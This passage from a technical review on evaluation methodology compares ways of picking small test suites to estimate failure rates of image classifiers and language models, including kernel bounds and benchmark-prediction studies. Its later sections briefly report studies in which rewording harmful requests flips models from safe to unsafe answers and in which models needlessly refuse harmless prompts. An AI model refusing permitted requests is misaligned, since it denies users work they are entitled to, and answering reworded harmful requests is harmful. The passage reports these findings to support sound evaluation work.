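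For three networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of a random subset. Li and colleagues then trained three networks on data in which two digits had swapped labels, so that, for example, every 8 was labeled 0. For these networks, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of a random subset.

The allocation would produce roughly this result if confidence carried no information at all. If all three strata failed equally often, the variance relative to a random subset would be

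0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

Almost all of this comes from the large stratum, which has 80% of the pool but only 20% of the tests. A network trained on swapped labels can be fully confident that an 8 is a 0, so many of its errors fall in that stratum. The loss came from testing confident answers less than their share of the pool. Stratifying did no harm, since a proportional allocation would have been about as precise as a random subset even with useless strata. The hospital can't know beforehand whether it is safe to test confident answers less, because it is running the test to find out how well the network fits its patients.

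### Matching the last hidden layer

Li and colleagues therefore proposed using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. A neural network passes each input through layers of simple units called neurons, and its final layer computes the answer from the last hidden layer's outputs. Those outputs are in effect an embedding produced by the model under test. Li and colleagues expected this embedding to remain useful when the predictions are wrong, because engineers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only its final layer.

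Their method, cross-entropy sampling, divides each neuron's output range into 20 equal bins. Let Pᵢ(z) be the share of the pool that falls in bin z for neuron i, and Qᵢ(z) the share of the suite. With m neurons, the method looks for a suite that minimizes

−(1/m) Σᵢ Σ_z Pᵢ(z) log Qᵢ(z)

This quantity is lowest when every neuron's outputs have the same distribution in the suite as in the pool. The search starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five inputs, adds the group that gives the lowest value, and repeats until the suite is full. The estimated accuracy is the unweighted share of correct answers on the suite.

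Ideally, the suite would also match the combinations of neuron outputs, but there are so many that almost all would be empty. Li and colleagues match each neuron separately, assuming that the outputs are roughly independent. A suite that matched every neuron perfectly would give the right failure rate if failures were a sum of separate effects, one per neuron, but it could be wrong if failures depended on combinations. Neyman found the same weakness in purposive selection.

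The 20 experiments covered digits, steering angles for a self-driving car, and ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Some used swapped training labels, partly blocked or relit camera images, or photographs at reduced resolution. Most experiments used suites of 35 to 180 inputs, with 50 repetitions at each size. Cross-entropy sampling had between 0.375 and 0.708 times the variance of random sampling, and about half on average, so it needed about half as many labels for the same precision. The gain was smallest for the most accurate network, which failed on 1.3% of digits. This agrees with the earlier calculation that copying the pool's proportions helps less as failures become rarer.

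### PACE

Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, introduced PACE in 2020. They wanted a method without randomness whose choices an engineer could interpret. It has four steps:

1. Represent each input by its last-hidden-layer outputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the clustering in the next step works badly, reduce them to two dimensions and repeat it.
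2. Group the inputs with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without a preset number of them and leaves isolated inputs ungrouped.
3. Give the clusters 80% of the suite, in proportion to their sizes, and choose inputs from each with MMD-critic. This method was designed to explain a dataset through typical examples, or prototypes. Like herding, it adds them one at a time to keep the MMD between the prototypes and the cluster low.
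4. Fill the remaining 20% with ungrouped inputs, starting with the most isolated and repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen.

The 20% share doesn't depend on how many inputs are isolated, and PACE attaches no weights to correct for this. If isolated inputs make up 5% of a pool and fail 30% of the time, while the rest fail 10% of the time, the pool's failure rate is 11%, but the suite's would be about 14%. A larger suite would not remove the difference.

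Chen and colleagues tested PACE on 24 pairs of a network and a pool, at 14 suite sizes from 50 to 180. In four of the pools, half the images had been altered automatically to fool the network. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The figures for confidence strata cover only the 17 pairs to which that method applies.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 180 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
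| Random subset | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Confidence strata | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| PACE | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

PACE had the lowest error in 295 of 336 cases, and Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 51% over random selection. However, the comparison favours PACE because it uses different error measures. The other methods' error is the root-mean-square over 50 suites, while PACE always produces the same suite, so its error is the absolute error of that suite. If errors follow a normal distribution, the absolute error of a single random subset averages 80% of the root-mean-square and is below it 68% of the time. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated improvement from 51% to about 39%. Chen and colleagues also chose two dimensions after comparing four settings on the same 24 pairs, which may have inflated the result further.

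PACE's error also varied erratically with the number of labels. On one pool of partly altered images, it was 0.9 points with 50 labels, 7.1 with 110 and 0.7 with 180. A random subset of 110 typically had an error of 4.2 points. Because PACE involves no random draw, it provides no margin of error, so a developer who had stopped at 110 labels would have had no warning that the error was so large.

In the same experiments, cross-entropy sampling was on average no better than random selection from 100 labels upwards. On photographs of house numbers, its error fell from 5.8 to 4.7 points as the suite grew from 50 to 180, while the error of random subsets fell from 4.6 to 2.0. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues later found a network for which the method's error was larger with 800 labels than with 50. Such results suggest a bias, since random error would shrink as the suite grew. Li and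 colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased, but they assume that the suite has the same distribution as the pool. In practice, an empty bin makes the cross-entropy very large, so the search strongly favours unusual inputs, and the method doesn't reduce their weight afterwards.

MMD-critic's contribution to PACE is hard to isolate. PACE did worse when Chen and colleagues replaced MMD-critic with random selection within the clusters. But when they dropped the clustering and selected from the whole pool, MMD-critic did worse than the farthest-point rule.

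### Over-sampling likely failures

Engineers also want a suite to contain failures, which help them improve the network. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) proposed DeepEST, which searches for likely failures and afterwards corrects for over-sampling them.

The first input is a random one. From then on, DeepEST makes a uniform random draw with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8, it favours inputs with a warning sign, such as low confidence or a large distance from the training data. These weighted draws depend on the suite already containing an input whose warning sign passes a threshold, such as confidence below 0.7. The chance of drawing input i is then

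qᵢ = 0.8 × (weight of i / total weight of untested inputs) + 0.2 / (number of untested inputs)

After each draw, DeepEST estimates the number of failures in the pool as the number already found plus yᵢ/qᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the new input fails and 0 otherwise. It then estimates the failure rate by averaging these estimates and dividing by the size of the pool.

A failure without any warning sign is about a fifth as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform sampling, so it counts about five times as much. In a suite of 200, one such failure raises the estimated failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in a random subset. Without the uniform draws, the increase could be far larger.

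The experiments used five combinations of network and pool, with 200 tests and 30 repetitions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Precision here is the inverse of the mean squared error, so a relative precision of 2 means a random subset would need about twice as many tests to be equally precise.

| Network and pool | Failure rate | Failures found: random | Confidence only | Confidence and distance | Precision relative to random: confidence only | Confidence and distance |
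|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 1.0% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

When DeepEST used only confidence as a warning sign, it found the most failures but was less precise than random selection on every network. When it combined confidence with distance from the training data, it was more precise than random selection on three of the five networks, with large gains for the two that rarely failed. This is encouraging for developers whose models rarely fail. However, the method's largest errors come from occasional jumps, and 30 repetitions are few enough that none may occur, which would make the method look more precise than it is.

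*DeepSample* (2024) compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks. For one method, Guerriero and colleagues divided the pool into ten strata by a warning sign and applied Neyman's allocation, using the spread of the warning sign in place of the unknown spread of the outcomes. This method was among the three most precise in 22 of 24 comparisons, while random selection was among them in 12. The practical advantage was small, because statistical tests found no significant difference between most of the methods.

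The stratified method over-sampled inputs with warning signs only moderately. With confidence as the warning sign, it found about 38 failures in 200 tests on MNIST, compared with 15 for random selection and about 70 for more aggressive methods. One of the aggressive methods drew from strata in proportion to their total warning signs, and its estimates were sometimes far off when the network was confident and wrong. If confident inputs make up 80% of a pool but receive 4% of the draws, each one drawn counts 20 times as much as it would in a random subset. A single failure among them in a suite of 200 then adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimates are still unbiased, as they are after a wrong guess in Neyman's allocation.

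### Tests on shifted data

In *Aries*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared cross-entropy sampling, PACE and random selection on data that differed from the training data, using four networks and 13 kinds of altered images, such as brighter, blurred or snowy ones. The suites again had 50 to 180 inputs, chosen from the altered images. Neither cross-entropy sampling nor PACE consistently beat random selection. For images with altered contrast, PACE clearly beat cross-entropy sampling on only one of the four networks. Hu and colleagues averaged only five repetitions, which is too few to rank the methods reliably, but enough that a consistent reduction of a third or a half in the error should have been visible.

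Hu and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no new labels. It runs the network 50 times on each input, with some neurons randomly switched off, and records how often the most common answer appears. It assumes that, at each level of agreement, the network is as accurate on the new data as on older, labelled data. This assumption did not hold for a CIFAR-10 network on brightened images, where the failure rate among inputs with complete agreement rose from 0.43% to 4.90%. A developer who allocated tests using the old rate would have made the kind of tenfold underestimate considered earlier for Neyman's allocation.

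Aries averages two estimates of accuracy, one based on agreement levels, which was usually too high, and one based on the number of fully consistent answers, which was usually too low. The average was within 2.6 points of the true accuracy for every network and alteration, but the two errors may not cancel on other data.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 15 selection methods on images, film reviews and Android apps, with suites of 50 to 200 inputs. The shifts included altered images and text, newer apps, data from other collections, inputs designed to fool the network, and changes in how common each class was. Each shifted pool was half original inputs and half shifted ones. Methods that aimed for diverse inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it, such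 as cross-entropy sampling and PACE, and the kind of shift made no clear difference.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend diversity-based selection for estimating accuracy. This may not apply to a suite of a thousand prompts and a failure rate below 1%. A diverse suite overrepresents unusual inputs, so if those inputs fail more often, it will overstate the failure rate unless the results are weighted. With 50 to 200 labels, random subsets are often wrong by several points, so a bias of one point may be worth accepting to reduce that error. In the invented pool of prompts, however, a one-point bias would be more than twice the failure rate.

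### Failures hidden by the model's own representation

Cross-entropy sampling and PACE both normally rely on the last hidden layer of the network under test. If two inputs produce identical outputs at that layer, the network must give both the same answer. When their correct answers differ, at least one of the network's answers is wrong, and a method that uses only that layer cannot distinguish the two inputs. If that layer's outputs are nearly identical and only one of the network's answers is wrong, the kernel bound is very loose, as for the near-identical prompts considered earlier.

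The networks trained on swapped labels were an easy case in this respect. They failed on 20 to 23% of digits, about the share that two of the ten digits make up. Such a network can still separate 8s from 0s while mislabeling both, so its errors fill two whole regions of the representation. A suite with the right share of each region will have nearly the right failure rate, even though the network's confidence is useless. This probably explains why cross-entropy sampling did well, with 0.38 to 0.50 times the variance of a random subset.

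Other failures arise because the network doesn't represent a difference that matters. Training pushes a network to represent the differences that help on the training data, but does little to preserve others. Suppose a language model doesn't detect the signs that a person asking about pill doses is in danger. It would represent that question much like an ordinary dosage question and answer both the same way. If 2% of dosage questions come from people in danger, a suite with 20 dosage questions has about a 67% chance of containing none of them, however well it matches the pool in the model's representation. A random subset with 20 dosage questions has the same risk, but its margin of error accounts for it.

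A representation from another source might separate the two kinds of question. In the PACE experiments, raw input values (pixels, for images) worked about as well as the last hidden layer, and the network's output probabilities worked worst. For two CIFAR-10 networks, combining raw pixels with the last hidden layer reduced the average error by a further 14%.

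## Language-model test subsets and the choice of representation, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who shrink tests for language models face the same choice of representation as testers of image classifiers. For most of them, the pool is a benchmark, a collection of questions with known answers, and a failure is a wrong answer. They represent each question by a record of which earlier models answered it correctly, by an embedding of its text, or by the hidden states of models that have answered it.

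### Past results

The oldest of these approaches starts from a table of results with a row for each earlier model and a column for each question. With ten earlier models, each question becomes a list of ten ones and zeros, and two questions are close if mostly the same models got them right.

Anchor Points, which Rajan Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2023, clusters questions by how earlier models did on them. The developer tests a new model on one question from each cluster and weights each result by the size of its cluster.

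Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues followed in 2024 with tinyBenchmarks, which summarizes the table by item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Fuller versions give each model several abilities and each question a list of numbers for how much it draws on each ability. tinyBenchmarks clusters questions by these fitted numbers, estimates a new model's abilities from its answers to the chosen questions, and uses those estimates to predict its answers to the rest.

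Both methods assume that new models fail in the same patterns as old ones. Ling and colleagues note that after a large jump in model performance their advantage may shrink, and random subsets can remain competitive.

Methods that represent each prompt by which earlier models answered it correctly also need many earlier models. Five models allow only 32 different patterns of right and wrong answers, and ten allow 1,024. When failures are rare, most prompts share the same pattern. If ten earlier models each failed on 0.47% of a pool, at least 95.3% of the prompts would have no failures and therefore identical representations. A method that tests one prompt per cluster could then base 95% of its estimate on a single answer.

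### Hidden states

As a language model generates text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). These vectors are its hidden states. They contain more detail than a record of right and wrong answers, but those of different models have different lengths and meanings. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, proposed a method called RepCore that makes them comparable:

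1. Run about ten source models on the whole benchmark. For each answer, record whether it was right and the final layer's hidden state at the last token.
2. Convert each model's hidden states to a common length with a linear map of its own, then compress them to 32 numbers with a small network that all the models share. Train the maps and the network so that the 32 numbers predict whether the answer was right.
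3. Average the 32 numbers over the source models, cluster the questions, and choose the one nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Test the new model on the chosen questions. Fit a line that predicts its result on a question from the share of source models that got it right, and use the line to fill in the untested questions.

The experiments covered five benchmarks with 90 to 101 models each. With ten source models and 30 chosen questions, the average error was 4.9 percentage points for RepCore, 5.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 11.6 for Anchor Points. With five source models, the average error rose to 21.0 points for Anchor Points but only to 5.2 for RepCore. With 200 questions, the average error was 2.1 points for both RepCore and tinyBenchmarks, 2.3 for random subsets and 9.9 for Anchor Points.

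Some of RepCore's accuracy comes from the fitted line rather than the choice of questions. When Zhang and colleagues kept the line but clustered the questions by past results instead of hidden states, the error at 30 questions rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

Because RepCore doesn't use the hidden states of the model under test, a developer can use it to test a model whose internals are closed. It may also reveal distinctions that the model fails to represent. But the source models have to answer every prompt in the pool, and somebody has to grade enough of their answers to train the network. At a failure rate of 0.47%, 10,000 graded answers would include only about 47 failures.

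### Text embeddings and facility location

A text embedding requires no earlier results. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, tested text embeddings on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use. They collected results from 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

They choose prompts by facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. If w_ij is the similarity between prompts i and j, the coverage of a suite A is

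F(A) = Σᵢ max over j in A of w_ij

where the sum runs over the whole pool. Each pool prompt thus counts only its similarity to the most similar prompt in the suite.

Finding the suite with the highest coverage takes too much computation for large pools, so Yao and colleagues build one greedily, always adding the prompt that raises coverage most. In the five-prompt pool from the herding example, the first pick is again the prompt at 0.5, which gives a coverage of 2.56 out of a possible 5. Adding the prompt at 1 next would raise coverage by only 0.24, since the prompt at 0.5 already represents it well, whereas adding the prompt at 3 raises it by 1.78.

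Coverage has diminishing returns, meaning a prompt never adds more to a larger suite than to a smaller one contained in it. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher's 1978 theorem on such functions guarantees that the greedy suite reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest coverage possible for its size.

In practice, a few prompts can be slightly similar to almost all the others, so once these are picked, later picks add almost nothing. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only the highest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero. They tune how many to keep using earlier results from 12 of the 18 models and measure the error on the other six.

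### Coverage and score error

The 63% guarantee applies to coverage and implies very little about the error in a failure rate. With the crude kernel for the invented pool, which scores 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, a suite reaches full coverage once it contains one prompt from each group. The remaining 997 prompts could be anything, because they add no coverage. A suite with equal numbers from the three groups would have full coverage but an unweighted failure rate of about 7.4%, instead of 0.47%.

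Weighting each chosen prompt by the number of pool prompts it represents would correct this. If the similarity is a kernel k with self-similarity 1, the failure probabilities of a prompt x and its representative x′ differ by at most ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)), where ‖f‖ is the kernel norm of the failure function. Averaging over the pool gives

|weighted estimate − P(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2(1 − c))

where c is the average similarity between a pool prompt and its representative. Even if c is 0.99, the error can be as large as 0.14 times the norm, while the corresponding factor for a random subset of 1,000 is typically about 0.03. If the best possible suite had a c of 0.95, the greedy guarantee would promise only 0.60, and the factor would be 0.89.

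Yao and colleagues don't use such weights. They average a model's results over the chosen prompts within each benchmark, then average over the benchmarks that contain at least one chosen prompt. They report the error relative to the model's true score, both overall and as an average of the errors within the five kinds of ability. The overall error can be misleadingly small because an overestimate in mathematics can cancel an underestimate in coding.

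| Selection method | Overall error, 80 prompts | Error by ability, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts | Error by ability, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 0.084 | 0.213 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Facility location, text | 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| Clustering, text | 0.080 | 0.254 | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| Clustering, past results | 0.118 | 0.199 | 0.121 | 0.196 |
| Farthest point, text | 0.139 | 0.290 | 0.106 | 0.150 |
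| Farthest point, past results | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.089 | 0.162 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

Facility location with text embeddings did best at 80 prompts. When Yao and colleagues instead used representations learned from past results, the overall error at that size was 0.141, worse than for random subsets. With so few models, these representations were unstable. For one benchmark, the similarities learned from different groups of models had a correlation of only 0.30.

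Other results weaken the case for text embeddings. The farthest-point rule had a lower overall error with past results than with text at both sizes, and clustering had a lower error by ability with past results at 80 prompts. Even facility location had a slightly lower error by ability with past results at 200 prompts (0.107 compared with 0.113).

Past results are also more useful when they cover many more models. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues chose a few of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, to predict a model's scores on the others. They had results from 5,451 models and measured similarity between subjects only by the correlations between their scores. Five subjects chosen by facility location explained 92% of the variance in the remaining scores, compared with 89% for five random subjects.

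This accuracy would not be enough to measure rare failures. A relative error of 0.050 is 3 percentage points for a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, but it would be about 5 points for a model that succeeds 99.53% of the time, more than ten times that model's failure rate.

### Separating the embedding from the benchmark labels

Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so a prompt from one benchmark can't represent a prompt from another. This in effect stratifies the subset by benchmark, which could explain much of their method's advantage over random subsets. The true score gives all 35 benchmarks equal weight, but their sizes range from 30 prompts to 14,042. A uniform draw of 80 prompts from the pool would include only about 18 of the benchmarks, and a draw of 200 would include about 25. The missing benchmarks may also be why the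 overall error of random subsets hardly fell between 80 and 200 prompts, although chance error alone would have fallen by more than a third.

The experiment has no stratified random baseline, so it can't show how much the embedding adds once the benchmark labels are known. Facility location without the separation also beat random subsets at every size. But a text embedding easily distinguishes a coding task from a history question, so this version may have done better mainly because it spread the subset over the benchmarks.

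Tests within a single benchmark avoid the problem. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several representations on four benchmarks, using results from 100 models that were not used in the selection. Its own method has a small model reason through each question, then embeds the question and the reasoning together. The table gives average errors on MMLU in percentage points.

| Selection method | 1% of questions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
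|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Clustering, question text | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Farthest point, question text | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Clustering, question and reasoning | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Item response theory, 25 earlier models | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Clustering by text had four times the error of a random subset when using a fifth of the questions, about 2,800. Its error rose as the suite grew from 10% to 20% of the questions, which suggests bias rather than chance. Adding the reasoning removed most of this error but improved on random subsets by at most 0.3 points. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, clustering by text did about as well as random selection.

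One possible reason, according to Ling and colleagues, is that questions far apart in an embedding may still test similar abilities. The reasoning a question requires may predict which models fail it better than its vocabulary does. Yao and colleagues' embeddings also had information about what a question requires, because for most benchmarks they embedded the correct answer, the tests or the scoring criteria along with the prompt. Logged prompts come without any of these.

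Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, tested whether subsets that match a benchmark's questions in meaning also match its scores. They measured the match in meaning by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the subset's weight must move in embedding space to reproduce the full benchmark's distribution. On MMLU, random subsets and subsets optimized on earlier models' scores gave the most accurate estimates of the full benchmark's scores. They were also generally closer in meaning to the benchmark than subsets chosen by clustering questions on past results.

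Li and Xiong conclude that the two kinds of match are correlated, though not perfectly, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three methods. Random subsets matched the meaning slightly better than the optimized subsets at five of six sizes, but the differences were below half a percent. The distances depended mainly on how many questions were missing. For random subsets, dividing the distance by the share of questions left out always gives a value between 1.22 and 1.28. Most of the omitted questions apparently had no close match in the suite, whichever questions it contained.

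### Similar prompts with opposite results

All the kernel guarantees assume that similar prompts fail with similar probability. For safety prompts, a developer can test this by rewording a request without changing its meaning.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and wrote each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0% of the requests received a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Among 250 harmless prompts, 6 to 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another form.

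Randomness in the responses doesn't explain these reversals. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, with sampling randomness set to its minimum, none of the 370 safety labels changed. Some reversals may be between prompts that are far apart in the embedding, such as an English original and its Chinese translation. The rewording also sometimes changed the meaning. A judge model rated 92 to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions.

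The share of unsafe responses, averaged over the models, varied much less than the individual results, staying between 8 and 13% across the five forms. Erratic individual results undermine the kernel bound, but not the estimate from a random subset.

Averages can also shift with the wording of prompts. The 2026 paper *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested short introductions in which the user claims legal authority. Paraphrasing a claim to work for a supreme court raised refusals from 29 to 55 out of 200 in the model Apertus. In a Llama model, the two wordings led to 15 and 16 refusals. A suite drawn from logs with one customary introduction could therefore give badly wrong results for a deployment with another.

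The failure function can jump even where the model's behaviour doesn't change. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces needless refusals to the high similarity that models learn between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. If a model refuses both, the refusal is correct for the harmful prompt and a failure for the harmless one. The failure function is then 0 for the first and 1 for the second, although the two prompts are very close in the model's representation.

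One such pair with a similarity of 0.99 requires a norm of at least 7.1, as in the first section. If the pairs are unrelated, the squares of their minimum norms add up, so n pairs require a norm of at least 7.1√n. For a suite of 1,024, kernel halving has an error of at most 0.0125 times the norm, so about 130 such pairs in a pool of a million would bring its margin to 100 percentage points.

### Failure regions narrower than the kernel

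A smooth failure function can also defeat the bound if its failures occupy too small a region. Suppose that the probability of failure is highest at some point c in the embedding and falls off around it as

f(x) = p · exp(−‖x − c‖² / w²)

where w is the width of the region. The kernel is the squared-exponential one with bandwidth γ. The function f has derivatives of every order, and it has the same bell shape as the kernel. Yet if w is at most γ/√2, or about 0.71γ, its kernel norm is infinite.

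The reason lies in the frequencies that make up the two functions. A Fourier transform splits a function into waves, and a narrow bump needs more waves of high frequency than a wide one. *Neural-Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2024) gives the standard formula for the squared norm, which up to a constant is

∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω

where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel, and ω is the frequency. For the failure region, |f̂(ω)|² is proportional to exp(−w²‖ω‖²/2). For the kernel, k̂(ω) is proportional to exp(−γ²‖ω‖²/4). The ratio is therefore proportional to

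exp(−(2w² − γ²)‖ω‖² / 4)

If 2w² is greater than γ², the ratio falls towards zero at high frequencies and the integral is finite. Otherwise the ratio stays constant or grows, and the integral is infinite. *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Minh, 2012) proves the same threshold. The height p does not affect whether the integral is finite, so even a region where the model fails at most one time in a thousand has an infinite norm if it is too narrow.

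Regions slightly wider than the threshold can have enormous norms in high dimensions. Carrying out the integral in d dimensions gives

‖f‖ = p · [μ(2 − μ)]^(−d/4), where μ = γ²/w²

For a region 0.9 times as wide as the kernel, the norm is 1.03p in two dimensions and about 230p in 384 dimensions. The norm would be much smaller for prompts that vary in only a few of those 384 dimensions.

On a finite pool, the bound still applies to a finite-norm function that matches f at the logged prompts. But as more prompts fall inside a region that is too narrow, the norm of any such function grows without limit, so collecting more logs makes the bound looser.

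A rougher kernel, such as a Matérn kernel, avoids the infinite norm. According to *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), the squared-exponential kernel admits only functions whose high frequencies decay exponentially. A Matérn kernel requires only polynomial decay, according to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, and every bell-shaped region meets this condition. The norm still increases as the region narrows, and once the region is very narrow, halving its width multiplies the norm by about 2^α, where α is the kernel's smoothness parameter.

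### Narrowing the kernel

The developer could instead narrow the squared-exponential kernel until it fits the smallest plausible failure region. *Approximation beats concentration?* (2018) shows that shrinking the kernel to a fraction σ of its width multiplies the norm of a function already in the class by at most σ^(−d/2). Halving the width therefore at most doubles the norm in two dimensions, but in 384 dimensions the bound is a factor of about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is too large to be useful in practice.

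In the extreme case, the kernel is so narrow that every prompt in a pool of N has a similarity of 1 to itself and practically 0 to every other prompt. The squared norm of the failure function is then the sum of f(x)² over the pool. If a share p of the prompts always fail and the rest never fail, this sum is pN.

The discrepancy follows from the formula MMD² = A − 2B + C. For a suite of m different prompts with equal weights, A and B are both 1/N, because each prompt is similar only to itself, and C is 1/m. So MMD² is 1/m − 1/N, and the bound on the error is

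√(pN) · √(1/m − 1/N) ≈ √(pN/m)

With the running example's failure rate of 0.47%, a pool of a million and a suite of 1,000, the bound is √4.7, or about 2.2. An estimated failure rate can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound provides no information. If every prompt instead failed with its group's probability (0.1%, 2% or 20%), the bound would be 0.66, still about 140 times the failure rate. The actual standard error of a random subset of this size is about 0.0022.

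Every suite of m different prompts also has the same discrepancy under this very narrow kernel, so the developer has no basis for choosing between them. A wide kernel can distinguish between suites but excludes the narrow failure regions that this one admits. An intermediate width is useful only if failures vary on that scale.

### Estimating smoothness from a pilot

A developer could look for that scale in results from a pilot test or an earlier model, adapting a procedure that Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) used in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They built about 10,000 prompts from groups of paraphrases, filtered for harmlessness, and ran them on several models, most of them older. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted.

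Anonto and colleagues then scored each pair on differences in how the model processed the words internally, which doesn't directly measure smoothness. A developer would compare failure probabilities instead. One way is to pick prompts at random, find each one's nearest neighbours in the full pool, test both members of every pair, and group the pairs by similarity to see how quickly failure probabilities diverge as similarity falls. Random pairs from a small pilot would rarely be close enough to show what happens at short distances.

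The comparison has to allow for randomness in the responses. Two prompts that both fail half the time will give different results in half of single trials, although their failure probabilities are identical. If the developer samples r responses to each prompt, the expected squared difference between the measured rates is

(f(x) − f(x′))² + [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + f(x′)(1 − f(x′))] / r

The second part is pure noise. The developer can estimate it from the variation among responses to the same prompt and subtract it.

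The pilot also gives a lower limit for the norm. If y lists the failure probabilities at the pilot prompts and K is the matrix of similarities between those prompts, every function that matches these values has a norm of at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y). This limit never falls as the developer adds prompts. The kernel bound requires an upper limit, which a pilot can't provide without a further assumption, since prompts outside the pilot might fail in any pattern.

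A simpler check is to hide some of the pilot results and predict them from nearby prompts. If these predictions are no better than using each group's average failure rate, the embedding adds nothing to stratification. RepCore's hidden states passed a similar test. On questions held out of training, the trained network ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time in the best case. But those were benchmark questions on which wrong answers were common.

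At a failure rate of 0.47%, a random pilot of 500 prompts would contain two or three failures on average, and about 9% of such pilots would contain none. Suppose 0.1% of the pool lies in a narrow region where the model always fails. This region would account for about a fifth of all failures, but 61% of pilots would include no prompts from it. Only 9% would include at least two, the minimum needed to compare results within the region. The developer could search around any failure in the pilot, but would have no reason to search a region from which the pilot had no prompts.

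## Chosen subsets against random and stratified ones, 2025 and 2026

Most of the selection methods described so far beat random subsets in the studies that introduced them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared such methods under the same conditions, including a case developers often face before a release, in which the new model is better than every model with known results.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

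*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. A method could use the complete results of some models, called source models, but only 50 answers from each model under test. In one experiment, the source models were a random three quarters of all the models. In the other, they were the weaker half, and the models under test were the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points, including some results with 200 answers.

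| Method | Similar models, 50 answers | Stronger models, 50 answers | Stronger models, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random subset, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from the source models to predict a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from its answers to the subset. For similar models, it was more accurate than tinyBenchmarks, even though it used randomly chosen questions. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the one that predicted best gained only another 0.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prediction step rather than the choice of questions.

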